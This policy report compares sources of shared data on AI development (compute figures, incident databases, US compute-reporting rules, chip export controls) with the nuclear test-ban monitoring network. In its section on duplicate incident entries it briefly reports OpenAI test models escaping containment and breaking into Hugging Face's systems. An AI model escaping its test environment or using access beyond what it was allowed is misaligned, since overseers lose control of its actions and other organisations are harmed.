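# Existing Sources of Shared International Data on AI Development

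## What shared monitoring data means, and how the nuclear test-ban network provides it

A government that wants to follow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) needs to know who is training large AI models, where, and on how many chips. At home, it can ask companies for this information or require them by law to provide it. For other countries, it depends on data that someone else gathers or agrees to share, and no international body yet routinely collects such data and sends it to governments. Partial sources include databases of incidents, reports that companies file with governments, joint tests by government institutes, independent estimates of computing power, and trade records of AI chips. The common system that states have built to detect nuclear explosions provides a standard for judging these sources.

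### How compute is counted

Training means fitting an AI model to data. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the data better, and one such process on a set of chips is a training run. Nearly all of the work is arithmetic, so the usual unit is a single arithmetic step, called a floating-point operation (FLOP). Compute means the amount of this calculation, or the capacity to do it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses FLOP for the number of operations in a training run and FLOPS for the number of operations per second, which is a measure of a chip's speed.

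Developers of the largest models use thousands of specialised chips at once, and house them in AI data centres. Some chips are faster than others, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. The H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia, performs up to about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

The conversion from chips to speed is a multiplication. Ten thousand H100s have a combined peak of

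10,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ = 1.98 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Real training runs fall well short of the peak, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose this cluster achieves 40 per cent of its peak. Performing 10²⁵ operations would then take 10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 1.98 × 10¹⁹), or about 1.26 million seconds, which is a little over two weeks.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). This is a compute threshold: a number of operations, or of operations per second, above which a rule applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains why training compute is the most common measure. Fairly authoritative methods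 exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before training starts, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. The measure also has well-known weaknesses. A fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, because models then need less compute to reach the same ability, and training compute indicates little about how widely people will use a model. A training threshold also leaves out the compute a developer uses to run the finished model, a gap that *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses.

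A more basic problem for a foreign government is that the number comes from the developer. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no jurisdiction with such rules has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is right, or that developers have disclosed every run they should have.

### The International Monitoring System

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. By July 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to a factsheet from CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organisation in Vienna. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China, have not. CTBTO, formally still a preparatory commission, already runs the treaty's sensor network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), provisionally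 on a total annual budget of about $130 million. The system grew out of two decades of voluntary data exchanges among scientists.

The planned network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories, for a total of 337 facilities in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the following count of facilities certified by the end of 2025.

| Kind of facility | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
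|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, with data supplied on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | Radioactivity in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |

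The network is still growing. The University of Alaska Fairbanks reported the certification of another infrasound station, at Palmer Station in Antarctica, on 5 October 2026 (*UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*).

Measurements travel over a closed communications network to the International Data Centre in Vienna, most of them in near real time. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes how the centre processes the seismic and acoustic recordings. Software first goes through each station's data separately and notes the time, size and direction of every disturbance. It then works out which signals from different stations belong to the same event, which is difficult because there are typically more than 100 detectable earthquakes a day. The software produces a first list of events within an hour, uses it to request extra data from auxiliary stations,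 and issues better lists within four and six hours. Human analysts then check every event on the last list, removing false ones, correcting locations and looking for anything the software missed. Roughly half of the entries remain after this review.

The final step is to screen out natural events. Near a station, earthquakes usually produce small P-waves, the faster kind, and large S-waves, while explosions produce large P-waves and small S-waves. Depth also helps distinguish them, because many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can detonate a bomb.

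Member states receive the underlying data as well as the finished bulletins. Article IV of the treaty, in the text published by CTBTO (2023), obliges the secretariat to give every party all data, "both raw and processed", and equal access to everything in the archive. CTBTO already does this for the states that have signed. A government that distrusts the analysts in Vienna can reanalyse the original recordings itself. The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement about the nature of any event to the states.

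A dispute in February 2026 illustrates this division of labour. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said that China had carried out a nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. His evidence was a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles away. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, agreed that the ratio of the seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and he thought a natural event was still possible. China denied the accusation. The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said that the IMS had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). He said both were far below a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the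 network can identify a nuclear test. The data alone could not establish the cause. On-site inspections might, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force.

The recordings narrowed the argument to how to interpret one weak signal, but did not end it. Everyone involved knew roughly how small an explosion the network could miss.

### Five questions for any source of data

Many countries own seismometers, but the IMS is a shared monitoring system because, in addition to its size, it collects data continuously in a common format, uses sensors that the monitored state does not control alone, and gives all members equal access.

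The common format begins with certification. A station must meet CTBTO's technical specifications before its data count as official, and CTBTO reviews the certification after any change that significantly affects the measurements. Operators calibrate the seismic and infrasound stations every year. Analysts can therefore combine a recording from Namibia with one from Norway without first establishing what each instrument was measuring.

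The network is designed to collect data continuously, but in practice there are gaps. Each station is required to collect data 98 per cent of the time, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts average data availability in 2024 at 97.54 per cent for certified infrasound stations but only 87.82 per cent for the primary seismic network. CTBTO measures and publishes these gaps, so users can allow for them.

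Although the network is international, the states that host its stations, including China and Russia, own and operate them. In return, they must accept the secretariat's authority over the network as a whole and let its staff in to check equipment and communication links. Geography probably deters tampering more than these rules do, because shock waves cross borders. A state that interfered with its own stations would still have to worry about its neighbours' recordings, as the signal from Kazakhstan illustrates.

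Equal access applies only among governments. The general public does not get the full data stream, and researchers need a contract to use selected data free of charge. The CTBTO counted 28 such contracts at the end of 2025. Some governments also lack the staff and computers to use the data they are entitled to, and the CTBTO has supplied equipment to 19 of them since 2022.

With AI, the same concerns become five questions to ask of each source:

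- Who collects the data? A company that reports on itself knows the most and has the most to gain from a flattering figure. An outside researcher has the opposite problem.
- What do they cover? Coverage is the share of the real total that a dataset captures. A complete record of one country's companies may still miss most of the world.
- How large is the error? An estimate with a stated range is more useful than a precise number of unknown quality.
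- How fast do the data arrive? The cluster of 10,000 H100s in the example above could pass the EU threshold in about two weeks. An annual report would reach its readers long after the model was in use.
- Who may see them? Data that one government holds in confidence do nothing to reassure another.

### Why AI training is harder to sense than an explosion

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the surrounding rock, and the people responsible can weaken the signal but not eliminate it. Training an AI model uses electricity, gives off heat, and produces a file of numbers, but none of this sends a signal specific to AI that a distant sensor in another country could detect.

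*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI treaties, calculates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously and need cooling equipment that stands out on a satellite image. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chemical plants and large hospital campuses also draw heavy, steady loads, so the size of the load does not identify a site as an AI data centre. Smaller facilities stand out even less, since a hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre shipping container with a cooling unit much like those on many commercial buildings.

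Finding a data centre also does not show what its chips are doing. In *Proving the Negative*, a comparison of AI monitoring with nuclear arms control, Daley (2026) calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it takes so many chips and so much power, but adds that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. On-site measurements can have a similar problem. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn that measuring a whole data centre's power draw would be ineffective if other power-hungry work were running in the same building.

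A count of chips indicates computing speed, whereas the EU's threshold is a total number of operations. At 40 per cent of its peak, the cluster of 10,000 H100s performs about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is enough for one training run at 25 times the threshold, or for 25 separate runs that each stay just below it. The chips could also spend the year answering users' questions instead of training models. An observer could not tell from a satellite image which of these had happened. Developers can also spread one run over many smaller clusters, which, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), makes inspections for hidden sites less effective.

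The conclusive evidence about AI training is inside the data centre, in chip inventories, usage logs and network traffic. Daley argues that a monitor with access to this evidence could also learn, for example, how quickly a state can mobilise its compute and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. A seismic recording reveals far less about the country that hosts the station, which presumably made it easier for states to agree to share the raw data with everyone. Governments have no remote sensor for AI training, so they have to rely on documents, information that people hand over, and pictures of the buildings.

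## Incident records compiled from news reports

News reports are the easiest of these documents to obtain. When an AI system injures someone or leaks private data, journalists often find out, and several organisations collect their stories in public databases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs one of the largest, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which anyone can search. It held about 19,400 entries in late November 2026. These databases record harm or the threat of harm. A foreign government can learn from them what AI systems have done in public, but only occasionally how developers built them.

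### What counts as an incident

The OECD's definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
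- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so near misses count as hazards. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or serious harm to rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Each country may set its own threshold for what counts as serious.

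The definitions are broad. Damage to a company's reputation counts as harm to property, and training a model on proprietary information can be an incident before anyone has used the model. Still, a large training run that goes to plan and breaks no law would not normally qualify as an incident.

### From article to entry

The monitor's raw material comes from Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out what the software has done with them since November 2024:

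1. It retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags, such as "generative AI", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". There are about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify the individual articles from their full text, and the most common label wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard, whatever its summary suggested.
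4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the industry and the type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
5. The software looks for duplicates. It turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. For two lists **a** and **b**, it calculates the cosine of the angle between them, **a**·**b** ÷ (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when they point the same way. The language model then compares the new event with the ten closest existing entries and decides whether any of them belong together.

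The OECD's process runs daily and adds new articles to an event for four days, when coverage is usually heaviest. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. It gives two different figures for the number of entries produced each day, around 10 and around 30.

A recall by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, went through this process in June 2026. Thirteen of its robotaxis had driven into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California, and on 17 June Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles with the American road-safety regulator. Reuters, CNBC and other outlets reported it. The monitor's entry, *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S.* (OECD, 2026), is dated 18 June and lists physical injury as the type of harm, and consumers and the general public as those affected.

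The software classified the recall as an incident on the grounds that "harm or risk of harm" had occurred or was imminent. Under the OECD's own definitions, an event must cause harm to be an incident, and one that only poses a risk of harm is a hazard. The AI Incident Database's separate record of the same events, *Incident 1547* (2026), describes a risk of collisions but no injuries, which would make the recall a hazard.

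### Duplicates and doubtful entries

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The OECD's monitor has at least five entries from 2026 about this episode and its aftermath:

- 21 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*
- 23 July: *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation*
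- 28 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*
- 31 July: *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*
- 23 August: *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*

Some of these contain new facts, such as a proposed law or further breaches. But anyone who counts entries will count the original break-in several times.

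Duplication can greatly inflate counts. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They think the four-day window probably has a real effect on the monitor's counts, because newspapers may return to a case months or years later.

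The monitor also includes general articles that do not report a specific event. For example, *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (OECD, 2025) covers a year-long trend. Of 17 entries on the monitor's front page in late November 2026, ten were hazards, and six of those ten were forecasts or warnings rather than events in which an AI system nearly hurt someone. The six came from an AI researcher, JP Morgan, the Bank of Japan, Germany's financial regulator, Estonia's government and the Pope.

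*OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2025) shows how the software classifies individual articles. The entry contains 18 articles in English, Chinese and Spanish, and the software labelled 16 of them hazards. It treated another report of the same delay as background, and the last article, from a Chinese outlet, was about how much water AI consumes. Under the majority rule, these two did not affect the result. It is unclear why a company's decision to wait and run more tests should count as a hazard.

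The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and its published procedure does not include a human check of the entries. By contrast, analysts at the nuclear test-ban organisation review every event on the final automatically generated list.

### Collections with human editors

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which relies on people instead. Its founder, Sean McGregor, modelled it on incident reporting in aviation, which has helped to make flying much safer. Anyone may submit a report, and editors decide what to include. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by the first half of 2026, 84 per cent of them from 123 named contributors. The database's coverage therefore depends heavily on what a small group of volunteers happens to read.

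A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also reviews submissions from the public. Its scope is wider and, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), includes job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing.

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
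| Source of entries | Automatic news feed | Public submissions | Public submissions |
| Selection | Language models | Human editors | Human reviewers |
| Scope | Harms and plausible harms | Alleged harms and near harms | Incidents and wider controversies |
| Entries | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (first half of 2026) | 1,460 incidents (first half of 2026) | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |

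The OECD's total is about ten times that of the AI Incident Database, but much of the difference comes from their methods. The AI Incident Database added the Waymo recall on 19 June, a day after the OECD, but its record includes an editor's work. The editor had read the recall filing, grouped the 13 events and dated the record to the first of them, on 11 April. The date in the OECD's monitor is more than two months later.

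Adding the collections together would not give a better total. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database probably share many of their sources. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC as relying mainly on news and trade media. Agreement among the three is weak confirmation of an incident because all may depend on the same article. Researchers can download the whole AI Incident Database and recount the incidents, but the OECD's website exports at most 100 results at a time.

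### More incidents or more news

The number of recorded incidents is rising quickly. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that reports in the AI Incident Database grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. But journalists have also been writing much more about AI, so the OECD divides the number of incidents by the number of AI-related news events. In a talk on its monitor at the AAAI conference, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were increasing while this rate remained stable. By late November 2026, according to the monitor's front page, incidents were falling as a share of AI news.

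Suppose the monitor finds 20 incidents among 1,000 AI events in one month, and 40 among 2,000 a year later. The rate is 2 per cent both times. Reported incidents have grown only as fast as AI news in general, so greater press interest could explain the whole increase. But the rate would also be stable if actual harms had doubled and coverage of product launches, share prices and politics had doubled too. A stable rate is therefore a good reason not to treat the rising count as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous, but it is not evidence that the danger is constant.

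Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors that affect a raw incident count: how likely people are to report an incident, how much they use AI systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Dividing the count by the amount of AI news corrects, at best, for the likelihood of reporting. Measuring whether the systems are getting safer requires dividing by use.

They try this for conversations between Americans and chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and estimate that there were 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in an estimated 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations therefore rose, while their share fell from 60 to 33 per cent. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures about its own users to every other chatbot, but the OECD monitor's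 8 and 77 entries for those years could not have shown that the number rose while the share fell.

The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes have a growing share of the coverage, some have a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme's share can fall even when the number of reports about it rises. For example, if privacy accounts for 100 of 1,000 reports one year and 150 of 3,000 the next, its share falls from 10% to 5% although the number of privacy reports rises by half.

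### What does not reach the press

An event has to pass six stages before it enters one of these databases. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and disclose it. The report must then reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definitions. Mengesha and colleagues point out that biases at these stages multiply. If an event had a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, its chance of passing all six would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance at each stage, it would be less than 2 per cent.

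Incident records compiled from news reports are most likely to include sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model. The OECD's monitor collects news in many languages, which should reduce the bias towards English, but it still misses incidents that no news outlet reported.

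News reports are especially likely to miss events inside companies. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which affected another business, but the public might never have heard of it if the models had damaged only OpenAI's own systems. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents never become public and describes press reports as a starting point. On the AI Incident Database's website, McGregor argues that efforts to collect safety data are probably stuck unless companies' legal and engineering departments work together more closely.

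Near misses are even harder to find, because there is no victim to complain. The OECD's definition of a hazard includes them, but journalists rarely learn of a failure that an engineer caught in time. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and discusses near-miss reporting as one of the design choices. These reporting systems get their information from people involved in the incidents.

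The most serious gap for international monitoring is in countries without a free press. A government that controls its newspapers can keep an accident at a national laboratory out of all three collections. In late November 2026, the front page of the OECD's monitor included entries from Iran and Russia, but they concerned an AI-generated video and an AI avatar of Dostoevsky, both of which state media had chosen to publish. News databases depend on what such governments allow the press to report, whereas a seismic station in Kazakhstan can record an explosion in China without China's consent.

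### A common form for reports

The OECD hopes to fill some of these gaps by collecting reports directly. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose a standard form that anyone could complete, including affected users and the developer's own staff. They gathered 88 possible criteria from four existing systems and kept 29. Ten appear in at least three of the systems, and the other 19 add details they considered essential.

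Only seven of the 29 fields on the form are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it are all optional. This makes the form easier to complete, but two countries could use it correctly and still be unable to tell whether they had reported the same event.

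The OECD plans to accept such reports through its monitor and encourages national authorities to test the form. No government appears to have adopted the form outright. The European Union has come closest. Its AI Act requires companies to report incidents, and in draft guidance on those reports, the European Commission (2025) seeks to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible".

Even if everyone adopted the form, it would leave out most of the information a treaty on AI development would need. It has optional questions about the AI model and its training data, but none about how much compute the developer used or where the training took place.

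## Compute reporting to the US government under Executive Order 14110

In January 2024, the United States began a reporting programme that focused largely on the amount and location of compute, which the OECD's form leaves out. The programme lost its legal basis a year later, before the government had made the reports routine.

### From the order to its revocation

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. It directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or intending to, had to report their training activities, their security measures, the results of their safety tests, and who held the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster, a group of chips networked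 to work together, had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The power to demand the reports came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also controls exports, explained in a notice in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment, satellites and security software were already using AI. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build the most capable models,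 and whether those models were reliable and secure.

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September, it proposed a rule that would have required all companies that crossed certain thresholds to come forward and report every quarter, whether or not BIS had already identified them. The public had until 11 October to comment.

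Later that month, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) said that companies had reported their plans to train powerful models, the large clusters they possessed, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a model misbehave. It did not name the companies or give the clusters' number, locations or size.

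President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and just over three months after the comment period closed. It was one of 78 Biden-era orders he rescinded that day, according to the law firm Quarles' *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI*, which linked the decision to competition with China and to complaints from parts of the technology industry that the obligations could stifle innovation. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule before the revocation or since, so the quarterly reports never became compulsory.

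The revocation removed the instruction to collect the data, but the power to collect it comes from the Act. In principle, another president could restart the survey with a new order, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

### What companies would have had to report

Under the proposed rule, a company had to notify BIS if it was doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

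- conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second

BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations.

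Notices were due by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A company that planned in March to start a large run in June would list the run in its notice of 15 April, along with anything else planned until 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. If BIS sent its questions promptly, it could have the answers before the run began.

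The advance notice matters because large runs can be short. A cluster exactly at the threshold, achieving 40 per cent of its peak, would perform 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A quarterly report that covered only past activity could arrive two months after a training run had finished. Advance notice still left a gap, because a company that decided on a run on 16 April could complete it before its next notice in July.

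A company that had filed a notice but then had nothing more to report would have to say so for each of the next seven quarters. After that it could stop until it again had something to report. Without these negative reports, an agency that hears nothing from a company cannot tell whether the company has stopped training large models or has neglected to report them.

The questions had to cover training activities and their security, who possessed the model weights and how they were protected, red-team results, and other safety or national security matters. The proposal had a procedure for incomplete answers but none for checking whether a complete answer was true. Leaving out such checks was a choice, because the Defense Production Act lets the government inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony.

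The duty applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That range is surprisingly wide, given that BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS may not have wanted to reveal the survey's findings.

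### How many chips make a cluster

The cluster threshold looks exact, but converting it into chips requires a decision about precision, the number of bits that a chip uses to represent each number. An H100 is only half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. The threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second therefore corresponds to

10²⁰ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision, or

10²⁰ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

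The proposed rule did not specify which precision to use. It referred only to "integer or floating-point operations" for AI training, and developers can train models at either precision. A company with 70,000 H100s would be well above the threshold by the first calculation and well below it by the second.

BIS had resolved two similar ambiguities, each of which could have changed the result by a factor of two. The text excluded sparsity, a hardware shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles a chip's advertised speed. It also counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, as is usual in the industry.

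The definition of a training run also left unclear whether developers had to add together the operations used in different stages of training. It covered any process by which a model learns from data, including the later stages in which developers refine a model's behaviour. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the first stage and 4 × 10²⁵ in the later ones would exceed the threshold only if the stages were counted together.

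A single agency can settle such questions by issuing guidance or calling the company, but they are harder to settle when several governments pool their figures. If two countries adopted the American wording but chose different numerical precisions, one could report twice as much computing power as the other for identical data centres, and nobody reading the totals would know. The nuclear test-ban network avoids this problem by certifying its stations.

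### Objections to the proposal

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar objected that compute thresholds might miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. BIS had anticipated both points in its notice. It never had to respond formally, because agencies normally answer comments when they issue a final rule, and BIS never issued one.

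On the first point, BIS said that it would update the thresholds as technology advanced. This is only a partial answer, because catching capable models that need less compute would mean lowering the threshold. BIS suggested in its notice that updates might instead limit the number of additional companies affected, which would mean raising it. Independent estimates of training compute can help show whether 10²⁶ operations still marks the frontier.

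The reply on burden is more convincing. In September 2024 the reporting threshold for training runs was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models in use, and BIS described every company likely to be affected as a well-resourced technology company. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, which is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Few open-source projects could afford a training run large enough to require a report.

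BIS was also concerned about the security of the data it collected. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to gather and store it. A file containing the location of every large American cluster and the defences around the most valuable models would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. An international body that held the same information about several countries would be a more attractive target.

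### Why other governments did not see the reports

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing or disclosing the information it collects in these surveys, unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. According to the Federal Register notice, this protection would apply to everything companies submitted under the new rule.

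Confidentiality probably made companies more willing to answer fully, but it also meant that an ally could not learn how many large clusters the United States had just by asking BIS. The president would have to approve sharing the data, on grounds of American defence rather than international transparency. The purpose of the collection also discouraged sharing, since BIS was assessing the competitiveness of American industry, and governments do not normally give such assessments to competitors.

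The American programme could have given the US government an unusually good view of AI development within its borders while giving other governments no more than public announcements. This is almost the opposite of the equal access provided under the test-ban treaty.

### Export licences and the remote-access rule

Nothing comparable appears to have replaced the survey at the federal level. BIS still gathers information about AI chips through export controls. A company applying for an export licence has to say what it wants to send abroad, to whom and for what use. These applications can show where chips are going, but not how many operations a model took to train. They also leave out most domestic activity, because an American company does not need an export licence to install chips in the United States.

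A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the controls to cover who uses the chips as well as where they are. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not legally import. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using such remote arrangements to get around existing restrictions.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide and covers later resales and changes of use as well as the first shipment. Data centres that were already providing such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

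"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The export rules calculate TPP by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, this gives 15,840 at both 8-bit precision (1,980 × 8) and 16-bit precision (990 × 16), so TPP avoids the ambiguity in the proposed reporting rule. The new threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, whereas the proposed reporting threshold was equivalent to at least 50,500.

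The rule counts data centres together if their operators link them to work as a single system, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by dividing chips among several buildings. But the rule depends on what the exporter knows, so if a customer conceals who is renting the chips, BIS may never receive an application.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers might divert them. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report the transaction. These reports should give BIS a partial record of where American companies are building abroad.

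A wider system of export reporting never materialised. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes regulations from January 2025 that would have capped chip exports to most countries but let providers exceed the caps if they accepted strict security and reporting conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the regulations, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of what remained.

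### The White House Accord

The administration's main agreement with frontier developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which operate some of the world's largest data centres, are not signatories.

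*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board. The reported terms do not require companies to send these findings to the government, or to disclose training runs, chip numbers or data centres to anyone.

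The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

A separate government project may produce more information. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system through which AI companies can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The leaders of the White House task force behind the project have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", though the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules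 at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The planned system is for reporting problems, so a company whose 10²⁶-operation run went smoothly would have no obvious reason to use it.

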